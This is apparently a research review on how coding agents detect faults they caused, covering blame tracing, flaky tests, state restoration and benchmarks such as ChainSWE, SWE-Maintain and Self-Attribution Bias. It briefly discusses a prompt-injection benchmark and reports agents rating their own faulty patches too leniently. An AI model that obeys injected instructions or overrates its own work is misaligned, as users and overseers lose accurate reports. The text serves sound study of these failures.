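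### Tracing a line to the commit that wrote it

When the agent cannot rerun old versions, for instance because they no longer build, it can still find who last changed a suspicious line by using `git blame`, which lists the most recent commit that touched each line in a file.

In the ten-step example, this gives the wrong answer. The test stops at the line where the scheduler looks up `timeout`, and `git blame` shows the commit that added the scheduler. The agent would conclude that the fault is older than its own work, when the cause is its rename in a different file. Searching the history for commits that removed the word `timeout` would find the rename. The opposite mistake happens when an agent has reformatted a file. An old bug then looks like the agent's own because `git blame` lists it as the last editor of lines where it changed only the formatting.

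The SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005, looks for the origin of a bug by finding the commit that last touched each line that the bug's fix removed or changed. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 fixes to the Linux kernel, whose developers record which commit introduced each bug they fix. Between 40% and 60% of the commits that SZZ blamed had introduced the bug, and SZZ found between 40% and 60% of the commits that had introduced bugs.

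Any method of this type will make some of these errors. About 17% of the fixes involved a commit that SZZ cannot trace, usually because the fix only added lines, so there was nothing to look up. In over 13% of cases, the responsible commit and the fix had no file in common. In one of these, which closely resembles the rename, a developer changed a constant that several files used. Each file then needed a unit conversion, but the developer missed one. The later fix changed only the missed file, which the commit that caused the fault had not touched.

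Following each line through its whole history helps only a little. Lyu and colleagues did this and found the responsible commit in 3,115 of 17,552 cases that SZZ had missed. Combining several versions of SZZ does not solve the problem either, since *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) reports a set of fixes on which every version fails.

These algorithms start from a known fix, whereas an agent facing a new failure has only the place where the program stopped. Language models can make the search more flexible, but they don't remove this difficulty. The tool in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) runs a binary search over a file's history, using a model instead of a test to judge whether the bug is present in each version it checks. The model is also given the code from before and after the fix. Before the agent has repaired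 the fault, tracing is most useful for suggesting a suspect change, which the agent can then confirm or rule out with a rerun.

### When the test is unreliable

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a slow server. Running a flaky test only once before the edit and once after it can therefore mislead the agent about whether the edit caused a failure.

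Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its edit broke a test, and the test fails by chance in 0.1 of runs. The test passes once before the edit and fails once after it. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- If the edit broke the test, the test now fails every time.
- If it did not, the test still fails in 0.1 of runs.
- The runs are independent of one another.
- No other explanation is possible, so the remaining 0.7 belongs entirely to chance.

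Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the edit is to blame:

(0.3 × 0.9 × 1) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.333 ≈ 0.81

The 0.9 is the probability of the pass before the edit. It is the same under both explanations, so it cancels out. The earlier pass is useful for a different reason, which is that it rules out an older fault that makes the test fail every time. The remaining doubt of 0.19 comes from the single failure after the edit, so the agent should rerun the new version. If it fails three times out of three, the probability becomes:

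0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1³) = 0.3 / 0.3007 ≈ 0.998

The first assumption is the easiest to get wrong. An edit can introduce a fault that appears only sometimes, such as two processes writing to the same file in an unpredictable order. If the edit makes the test fail in half of all runs, three failures in a row still put the probability that the edit is to blame at about 0.98. But one pass after the edit would reduce that probability only from 0.3 to about 0.19, not to zero as under the first assumption. An agent that reruns a failing test up to three times and accepts the first pass would accept such an edit 87.5% of the time.

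Reruns may also not be independent. During a network outage, three reruns within a minute are likely to fail together, so they give the agent little more evidence than one run would. Alternating between the old and the new version helps, because an outage would make both fail.

Chance failures do more damage in a search, where each result determines what the agent tests next. In the bisection of 64 edits, one chance failure on a good version permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If every edit is equally likely to be the cause, half of the tested versions are good on average, and the search finds the right edit with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. If the agent counts a version as bad only after three failures in a row, the probability rises to about 0.997. Delta debugging has the same weakness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) warns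 that a single pass or failure can make the algorithm discard relevant elements or keep irrelevant ones.

### What Git does not restore

All these methods assume that restoring the old version undoes the agent's action. But Git restores only the files it tracks, and an agent that runs commands also changes things Git doesn't track.

Suppose the agent renames a column in a database and updates the code to match. A test elsewhere then fails because it queries the old column name. The agent sets its changes aside with `git stash` and reruns the test, but the column still has its new name in the database, so the test fails again. The agent concludes that the fault was there before it started, although its own command caused it.

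Restoring the old code with Git usually leaves installed packages unchanged, because most projects keep them in a folder that Git ignores or outside the project altogether. If the agent upgraded a library and the new version broke the scheduler, the old code will fail too, and the agent may wrongly conclude that it did not cause the fault. A tracked file may list the old version number, but restoring that file does not reinstall the old library.

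Testing a running service can mislead the agent both after a change and after undoing it, because many programs read their settings only at startup. A scheduler that started before the rename keeps working until its next restart, so a check before then will not reveal the damage. If the scheduler restarted after the rename, restoring the old key name in the file has no effect until another restart, so the agent may wrongly conclude that the rename was not the cause.

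To test whether its own change caused the fault, the agent has to undo the effects of its commands as well as its file edits, for example by renaming a column back, reinstalling the old library or restarting a service. Restoring a snapshot of the whole container or virtual machine from before the session is more reliable, although a disk-only snapshot does not bring back what a service had in memory.

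### Rerunning the agent

The methods so far rerun a test to find out what broke the code. To learn why an agent misjudged a failure, for example why it treated the scheduler's missing key as an old bug, a researcher has to rerun the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that most published explanations of agent failures skip this step and rely on someone reading the finished logs and labeling each failure. They had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found one paper in which researchers restored an executable state from the middle of a run and let the same agent continue, and the other coder found three.

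They object that a log shows which things occurred together but not which of them mattered. They illustrate this with ActBench, a collection of safety tests in which attackers hide harmful instructions in material the agent reads. In 84.9% of the runs where the attack worked, the instructions had arrived in a response from an outside service. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because the benchmark's designers had placed the instructions there in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and the harmful behaviour, the data were compatible with no difference between services and local files. Similarly, if most agents that misjudge a fault have long histories, the length may be the reason, or difficult tasks may produce both the long histories and the mistakes.

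Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose to restore the moment before the agent's decision, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. They distinguish four ways of changing the history, which one could apply to step 8 of the example as follows:

- Healed history replaces earlier errors with correct steps. The agent would see a record in which it renamed the key everywhere.
- A provenance swap would show the agent a colleague making the rename.
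- A placebo replaces the history with neutral material of the same length, to test whether length alone has an effect.
- Counterfactual injection adds something that was not there, such as an error or a summary that omits the rename.

Each of these tests changes the agent's information but not the files, so it can show what influences the agent's judgement but not whether the rename broke the scheduler. The first would also make the record contradict the files, because it would describe a complete rename while the scheduler still used the old key. To measure the full effect of an error that also changed the files, researchers have to restart from before the error or alter the history and the files together.

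The comparison is reliable only if the state is restored accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions. They saved each state, restored it in a new process with the same random seed, and compared what followed with the original run. The saved and restored states had identical digital fingerprints, but the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

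The cause was the random number generator. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the original run had already used some of them, while the restored process started again from the beginning. Five restored copies of each state matched one another every time, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers also restored the position in the random sequence, all 24 states matched the original run. Replaying the recorded actions from the start also worked.

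This is a warning about method more than a finding about agents, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would alter a model's decisions. Their script retried failed tools until they worked, so the final grade never changed. In a second environment, they found a potentially more serious fault. When they restored a database by copying its files back, the program kept using a copy in memory and ignored the restored files without any error message. They noticed only because they compared the database's contents with the saved version. An agent that restores a database to test its own change needs to make the same comparison.

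The model's answers can also vary between identical runs. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by an outside company, the answers differed in all four comparisons, while a model on servers they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. With an externally hosted model, a single pair of runs therefore cannot show that a change in the history altered the agent's verdict. Researchers have to run each version of the history many times and compare how often the agent blames itself.

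## How often agents cause the faults they later meet

Existing studies measure how much worse agents do when they start from their own earlier code, how often their edits make passing tests fail, and how often they destroy their own correct work during a task. They don't measure what share of the failures an agent meets were caused by its own earlier actions, which an agent would benefit from knowing. Most also hide the tests from the agent, as SWE-bench does.

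### Starting from one's own fixes

For the ChainSWE benchmark, Jin and colleagues collected 304 bugs from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. Seven models worked through the chains in three modes:

- In the reference mode, the agent starts each bug from code that contains the developers' fixes for the earlier ones.
- In the sequential mode, it starts from the code it left after the previous bug, in a new conversation.
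- In the memory mode, it starts from its own code and keeps the earlier conversation.

Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs in the reference mode, 36.5% in the sequential mode and 36.9% in the memory mode. Each model ran with three methods of managing its context, and all 21 combinations did worse in the sequential mode than in the reference mode. The loss grows along the chain. Averaged over the seven models, the success rates on the three-bug chains are:

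| Mode | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Sequential | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Memory | 55% | 35% | 23% |

As expected, the three rates agree on the first bug, which is the same task in every mode. The reference row also shows that the later bugs are not inherently harder.

When agents used the simplest context method, which keeps the full transcript, Jin and colleagues counted 663 failures on second and third bugs in the sequential mode. Of these, 318 (48%) were chain errors, which disappear in the reference mode, where the agent starts from the developers' code. The other 52% occurred in both modes. These counts do not match the published success rates, which imply about 900 later failures and at least 440 chain errors. Chain errors would make up about half of the failures either way.

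In 40% of the chain errors, the agent's final code failed a test that should have kept passing. Jin and colleagues describe this as breaking working code, which is sometimes too strong. The list of such tests comes from the developers' history, so it can include tests that never passed on the agent's code. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced the second bug but did not change the library. Several supposedly working tests then failed after the third bug, probably because they checked the fix that the agent had never made.

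In a plainer case, GPT-5.5 was fixing a bug in the library DSPy and also changed a file that the developers' fix had not changed. The next bug involved that file, and four previously passing tests then failed. In another 25% of chain errors, the new bug stayed unfixed but nothing else broke. In 34%, the agent produced no usable change or the tests could not start.

### The same task from two histories

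Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison with SWE-Maintain, their set of 100 three-task sequences from 50 Python projects. They ran every second and third task twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with the agent's own, always in a new session. They tested five coding systems, each with the models GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

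Starting from their own code lowered the agents' success on the new task by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse. When Pan and colleagues also required the tests from earlier tasks to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

The first task provides a check on chance variation, because both runs start it from identical code. On that task, agents did 1.8 points better in the runs that later used their own history. Chance variation therefore seems too small to explain the later losses, and the first-task difference was in the opposite direction.

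They then separated the pairs by the condition of the agent's code at the start of the task:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from agent's code | Change in success on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

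In the second group, the agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers'. When Pan and colleagues also removed the cases where earlier work had already solved the next task, along with a few they could not check, the agents did 2.7 points better with their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. They conclude that agents do worse on later tasks because of failures they left behind, and that agent code which passes its tests is no harder to build on than the developers' code.

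That conclusion holds for the easier tasks. The second group contains sequences where the agent had already succeeded, and the success rates from the developers' code show that its tasks are much easier than the first group's. Agent-written code might still lower success rates on harder tasks.

The agents never saw the earlier tests, and nobody asked them to repair earlier work, so the 1.9% cannot show that they fail to recognise their own damage. Part of the gap between 23.7% and 1.9% also comes from the scoring, because any inherited failure that an agent leaves unfixed counts against it.

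Some of this damage came from work the agent hadn't done, rather than from something it had broken. In 28% of the cases in the first group, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the tests failed because the work was missing. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In another 26%, names were missing or functions took different arguments from those the tests expected. Some of these failures may reflect reasonable choices by the agent that didn't match tests written for the developers' design. Results on the new task were still 4.4 points worse when Pan and colleagues counted only code that ran but gave wrong results.

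Code can pass its tests and still be incomplete. In one sequence, an agent had to make a library for cron schedules work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole module. The agent rewrote only the calls that the task exercised, and its code passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history relied on the developer's definition, so on the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed on undefined names in code unrelated to the request. An agent seeing those errors could easily mistake them for an older fault, as with the scheduler in the ten-step example.

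### Why the two estimates differ

On second and third bugs alone, the loss in ChainSWE is about 35 points, far more than either figure from SWE-Maintain. ChainSWE's reference mode repeats the same bug from the developers' code, which separates the task's difficulty from the effect of inherited code. Pan and colleagues overlook this mode when they write that benchmarks such as ChainSWE cannot separate the two. The larger loss in ChainSWE must therefore have another explanation.

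Some of the difference comes from the scoring. Jin and colleagues count a bug as fixed only if the tests of existing behaviour also pass, and those can include tests of earlier fixes. Their measure is therefore closer to the one with which Pan and colleagues found a loss of 14.0 points than to the one with which they found a loss of 5.6.

The two groups also chose their tasks differently. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which the developers' fixes changed some of the same files, functions or classes. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional connection with the earlier ones, so a mistake has less chance to spread. Jin and colleagues also ran another model, Qwen3.7-Max, in the reference mode and dropped every chain in which it failed on half or more of the bugs. They did this to exclude bugs that are too hard from any starting point, but the filter also favours bugs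 that are easy once the developers' earlier fixes are in place, which probably widens the gap between the two modes.

The reference condition also differs. In ChainSWE, it includes the developers' fixes and tests for the earlier bugs. An agent can read and run those tests, and may learn from them how the neighbouring code should behave. In the sequential mode, as Jin and colleagues describe it, the agent starts the next bug with its own changes and without those tests, so some of the loss may come from missing information. Pan and colleagues hid the tests in both conditions.

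The ChainSWE results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. In Jin and colleagues' breakdown by source dataset, success rates are 2.0 to 9.9 points lower in the sequential mode than in the reference mode. Weighted by the number of chains, the rates average about 57% in the reference mode and 50% in the sequential mode, a loss of roughly 7 points, but the main results show a loss of 22. If the smaller figure is right, the loss on later bugs is about 11 points and the two studies' estimates are nearly the same. Until someone resolves the inconsistency, the SWE-Maintain estimate is safer.

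Both studies also ran each task only once per condition, so an agent may succeed from one starting point and fail from the other by luck. Such luck mostly cancels out in an average, but not when researchers label individual failures. In Pan and colleagues' 647 pairs with sound starting code, agents solved 38 tasks only from the developers' code and 53 only from their own. Under the rule for chain errors, those 38 would count as failures caused by the agent's earlier work. They make up about 14% of the agents' failures in that group, even though the agents did no worse overall from their own code. The agent's earlier work did cause some of the 38, such as the cron failure, but others are probably luck. The 48% in ChainSWE is therefore likely somewhat too high.

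### Whether remembering helps

Of these studies, ChainSWE comes closest to testing whether a record of earlier actions helps an agent. In both its sequential and memory modes, the agent continues from code it wrote itself. In the memory mode, it can also read what it did and why, including the earlier bug reports.

Averaged over the three context methods, GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8% with the record. The other six models stayed within about two points on average. GPT-5.5's gain also depended on the context method:

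| Context method | Sequential mode | Memory mode |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| Summaries of older history | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Separate models view and edit files | 35.2% | 43.4% |

Even GPT-5.5 did not benefit from memory when given the full transcript. Its gains, of 7.3 and 8.2 points, came only with the two methods that had lowered its score in the sequential mode. These gains are probably not all due to chance. If 14% of bugs changed outcome between two runs, as in Pan and colleagues' group with sound code, chance would rarely produce a difference above about 4 points on 304 bugs. However, bugs in the same chain are related, which makes large chance differences more likely. GPT-5.5 also gained more on third bugs than on second ones, as expected if the record helps more when there is more earlier work to remember.

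One reading is that most models had the record and failed to use it. With the full transcript, the longest context in a chain averaged about 64,000 tokens, and the models accept at least 200,000, so lack of space does not explain the result. If the memory mode gives the agent the earlier bug report, its own changes and the reasoning behind them, the agent has enough information to notice that it changed only two of five files. GPT-5.5's gains suggest that the record contained useful information.

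Jin and colleagues prefer the other interpretation, that the damage was already in the code and a longer conversation could not undo it. They are right in that remembering a faulty edit does not repair it. But the agents could still change any file, and most of the traceable damage was unfinished work that they could have completed. This interpretation is therefore incomplete without a reason why the agents did not go back and repair the damage.

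One explanation is that the tests were hidden. Nobody told the agents that an earlier fix had failed, so the record showed a task they believed they had finished. With no sign of a fault, they had little reason to reopen the work. The result is therefore better evidence of whether agents review earlier work unprompted than of whether they can recognize faults they caused. GPT-5.5 may also have benefited simply from already knowing the project. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing agents the failing tests, with and without the earlier conversation, and recording whether they return to the edit that caused the failure.

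### Regressions over longer projects

*SWE-CI*, a benchmark by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), gives agents information about failures. In each of its 100 tasks, two agents start from an old version of a Python project and have at most 20 rounds to bring it up to a later version. One agent, the architect, reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. The other, the programmer, changes the code. If the programmer breaks a test, the architect can see that failure in the next round.

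Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and counted how often each got through all the rounds of a project without a regression. Most did so in fewer than a quarter of the projects, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. A project with one broken test counts the same as one with hundreds, so these figures measure how common regressions are, not how serious.

In SWE-CI, agents regularly meet faults they caused. But the architect's list mixes tests that the programmer has just broken with tests for features that nobody has built yet, and Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the architect could tell the two kinds apart. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, while for 11 of the 20 each regression tended to affect a smaller part of the test suite. Chen and colleagues suggest that the easy requirements come first, after which the models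 resort to trial and error.

In *SWE-CHAIN*, a different benchmark from the similarly named ChainSWE, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 155 successive release upgrades across nine Python packages. Each upgrade started from the agent's own previous version. On average, agents passed 44.8% of the tests for new behaviour. They broke roughly one working test for every two new ones they passed, which corresponds to a precision of 65.4% (new tests passed, divided by new tests passed plus working tests broken). The tests came from the target release, so a deliberate change of behaviour did not count as a break.

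These figures were measured after the agents had one chance to repair errors that stopped the code from running properly. That chance raised the precision of Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer, from 67.4% to 80.6%. Many of its broken tests therefore came from faults it could repair once told about them. A single bad import can also break hundreds of tests, so the number of broken tests exceeds the number of mistakes.

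The rates depend heavily on the agent. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four coding agents on 372 bugs that require changes in several places. Claude Code repaired 93.28% of them and Qwen Code 25.81%. On average, Claude Code left 2.47 fewer failing tests than it started with, while the weaker agents often added new failures. This measure subtracts new failures from repaired ones, so an agent that fixes three tests and breaks two scores the same as one that fixes one and breaks none.

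### Losing a correct fix within one task

Agents can also damage their own work within a single task. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 trajectories with the developers' fixes. For one agent program, SWE-Agent, it examined 914 failed attempts at SWE-bench problems in which the agent had found the right place to edit, meaning that it had edited at least half of the functions the developers changed.

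Kim and colleagues put 39.7% of these failures in a category they call coherence collapse, in which an agent reaches the right code and then overwrites it or keeps changing it without progress. The category has two parts:

- In 97 failures (10.6%), an intermediate edit closely resembled the developers' fix, but the final version was wrong.
- In 266 failures (29.1%), the agent edited the right file at least three times without coming close to the developers' fix.

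Only the first group gives evidence that an agent had a good fix and lost it. In the second, the agents reached the right file, but nothing shows that they ever wrote correct code there. The total also depends on the thresholds Kim and colleagues set for resemblance, and it ranged from 36% to 56% when they varied them. A second researcher labelled 100 failures without seeing the automatic labels and agreed with them on the broad category in 90 cases. In the other ten, the researcher labelled the failure as coherence collapse and the automatic rule had not assigned that label.

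Even among the 97, most intermediate edits only partly matched the developers' fix. Five were identical to it apart from spacing, and 25 were nearly identical. In one of the five, the fix was to make Django, a web framework, skip a length check when a text field had no maximum length. The model Qwen3-32B wrote the right condition at step 34. Fourteen steps later it made the same change again, but replaced a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a line that text fields need to work.

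Kim and colleagues submitted the five versions identical to the developers' fix to the benchmark's tests, and all five passed, as they should. This shows that the agents had held a correct solution. The researchers conclude that a checkpoint, which would save a version as soon as it passes the tests, would have recovered these tasks. The evidence for that is weaker, because they did not rerun the agents with a checkpoint. They also found the five versions by comparing them with the developers' fix, which a working agent doesn't have. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, so the agent would have to write a good test of its own to know when to save.

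Long runs do not seem to explain why agents lose good fixes. The first group made up 10% to 11% of failures in both short and long trajectories. The second group grew from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of trajectories to 52.9% in the longest quarter. But an agent that keeps changing its approach produces a longer trajectory, so length may be a result of the problem.

In another Django example, GPT-5 ran into a small problem it had caused. It was correcting how the framework reads two-digit years, and it edited the right code twice. Its next two edits failed because they were meant to replace text that its earlier edits had already changed. GPT-5 then left the file and submitted a change to an unrelated part of Django. Kim and colleagues did not examine whether it understood why the edits had failed.

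### How long an error stays hidden

GPT-5 met the consequence of its edits within a few steps. The delay is often longer in work at the command line, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*. They studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by seven models that date mostly from 2025. A model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and decided the final ones. They marked the decisive error, which is the one that in hindsight determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign that something was wrong:

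| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point of no recovery | about 12 |
| First visible sign, where there was one | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

Agents usually had fewer steps in which to recover than the table suggests. The median gap within a run between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap. "No recovery" means only that the agent did not recover, though it may have been able to.

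In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so GPT-5 assumed it had worked and created every page in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. To find the cause, the agent would have had to look back past 20 steps without a visible error to the failed command at step 2.

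Zhao and colleagues also classified the origin of each decisive error. About 90% originated with the agent. In 57.9% of cases it had misused or failed to check information available to it, and in 32.8% it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. The other 9.4% came from problems in the environment, such as an outside obstacle beyond the agent's control. The study covers only one decisive error per failed run, and an agent may meet many smaller problems that were there before it started, so the share of all anomalies that an agent caused itself may be lower.

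These errors were hard to find while the runs were under way, even with a complete record. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of each of 600 runs and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that had when it was told only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also told the task's main requirements. Its alarms were usually right, but they rarely came before the point of no recovery. Sonnet was judging other agents' runs, so the result reflects the difficulty of finding errors in a record, apart from any leniency a model might show towards its own.

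In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but before the point of no recovery, agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Some of this difference arises because in many failed runs the first sign appeared after that point, so agents had nothing to respond to before it.

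After the point of no recovery, agents in 24% of the failed runs recognised that something was wrong but spent most of their remaining steps repairing the wrong cause. These repairs lasted a median of 21 more steps and used 39% of all the steps agents took after that point. Zhao and colleagues did not record what the agents blamed instead, which could have been older code, the environment or a different action of their own.

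## Whether models judge their own actions as strictly as others'

An agent may judge its own earlier work less strictly than a colleague's. Researchers test for this leniency by keeping the content the same and changing who appears to have produced it. If a model corrects a mistake in someone else's work but misses the same mistake in its own, it has the knowledge to correct it.

The chat format makes these experiments easy to arrange. The harness labels each message with a role, such as system, user, tool or assistant. The assistant is the model, so an agent's past edits and commands appear in assistant messages and their results appear in tool messages. Researchers can also write part of an assistant message, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there.

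### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong answers in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and tested 14 open models. None was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to think at length before answering. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model objected and gave the right answer, but when the same statement was in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting the error.

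Tsui measures the difference as follows, where success means reaching the right final answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%, on errors ranging from slips in trivial sums to faulty steps in long solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

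Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. So the models could correct most of these errors but did not start doing so on their own. Tsui attributes this to the example answers used in training, most of which contain no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Training examples written by reasoning models are full of such words, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model that still had a blind spot of 0.49 on the easiest questions.

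The role also affects the model's internal activity. In two small models, Tsui computed the average difference in activity between errors in the model's reply and errors in the user's message. Subtracting that difference while a model processed its own errors made it correct more of them. "Wait" hardly changed activity along the direction of that difference, so it seems to work in another way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a mathematical theory in which the blind spot depends on how an error's influence spreads through the model's attention layers.

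Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to agents. First, the error's position changes with its source. A model responds to a user's error in a new reply, but has to correct its own error partway through a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of position and source. Second, the models in this test lacked the regular opportunities to reconsider that an agent has, since an agent gets a new turn after every tool result.

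The models also had not made these errors themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share. This range is also a better guide than 64.5% to how much changing the label alone would help with real mistakes, many of which a model misses regardless of who made them.

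### Moving a claim out of the model's own thought

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the written thought of an agent that was solving a problem. In every condition, they then gave the agent a new turn and told it to audit its reasoning and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong. In some conditions, they also put an exact copy of the claim in a user message, a tool result or a block marked "memory" in a system message. The original claim stayed in the thought throughout.

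Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each response explicitly identified the claim as wrong, including the responses it had written itself as the agent. Llama-3.3-70B judged a sample of 200 responses again and agreed with 92.5% of the verdicts, but with only 82.5% of those that Qwen2.5-72B had given on its own responses. Some of the results, each from 30 problems, were:

| Model and task | In the thought only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in memory |
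|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one external label raised the rate significantly. The largest gain in each of these ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, and nine of the ten remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The samples are small, so a single problem changes a rate by 3.3 points. They also include only problems where the agent had left the claim uncorrected before anyone asked for an audit, so the percentages do not show how often agents miss such errors in general.

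A copy of the claim draws attention to it, which could explain the gain even if ownership plays no role. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B by repeating the claim inside the thought. The rate rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% when the copy was in memory. General warnings did no better, and the rate was 3% after a message that previous thoughts might contain errors.

In further controls, the role label looked less important than the headline result suggests. A copy in plain brackets or another unlabelled wrapper reached 33% to 40%. When the researchers kept the copy in a system message but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense word, it reached 30%. The system role by itself therefore added nothing measurable, and most of the gain came from presenting the claim as something retrieved from memory. It helped the agent to have a specific statement with a recognisable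 source, which it could name and reject.

A model can also reach the right answer without explicitly correcting the error. With the claim only in its thought, Qwen2.5-72B gave the correct final answer in 77% of the problems but named the error in 17%. It usually recalculated without comment. When memory also held a copy of the claim, Qwen's share of correct final answers rose to 80% and Llama's fell from 70% to 57%, but neither change was statistically significant.

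Silent recalculation is enough in arithmetic because a wrong number does no harm once the model stops using it, but a renamed key stays in the settings file. An agent that works out how to make the scheduler run, without identifying the rename as the mistake, may make the compensating repair from step 9 of the example.

Chen and colleagues also tested how often an agent adopts a wrong claim as its answer. On arithmetic problems it had previously solved correctly, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thought, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from a user, a tool or memory. These tests used a different prompt and different problems from the audits, so the 83% is not the rate at which an error survives an audit. Adoption of the claim in memory rose from 3.3% to 70% when one added sentence told the agent to treat the memory as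 true and not to verify it.

### Rating one's own code

Programmers sometimes ask an agent whether the code it has just written is correct. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's rating of code depends on where the code appears. They had models write a patch, or code change, for each of a set of SWE-bench problems that an older model had failed to solve. The models then rated the correctness of patches on a ten-point scale, and the researchers used the benchmark's tests to determine which patches worked.

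A model rated its own patches in the same reply as the patch, in its next reply, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The patch was the same in all three formats.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones, using a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results for GPT-5 were:

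| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, patch in the user's message | 0.99 | About 1 in 100 |
| Next reply in the same conversation | 0.92 | About 8 in 100 |
| Same reply as the patch | 0.89 | About 11 in 100 |

GPT-5 could therefore distinguish its good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly, but it did this less well when the patches appeared as its own. This was mainly because its ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. Raising all the ratings equally would have done less harm, because the patches would have stayed in the same order.

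The conversation format alone does not explain this leniency. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though it had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Khullar and colleagues also compared several models and found that the leniency was concentrated in cases where a model rated a patch it had written. Telling a model who wrote the code had much less effect. In a separate test on patches with security flaws, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody.

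If the same holds for agents, a commit labelled "coding-agent" in the Git history would not make an agent lenient. The agent would be more likely to be lenient in the conversation where it made the edit. A developer can avoid that by sending the edit to a new conversation for review, but the reviewer would then lack the agent's knowledge of what it did and why. Compaction might have a similar effect within one conversation, because it turns an agent's actions into a summary, but Khullar and colleagues did not test this.

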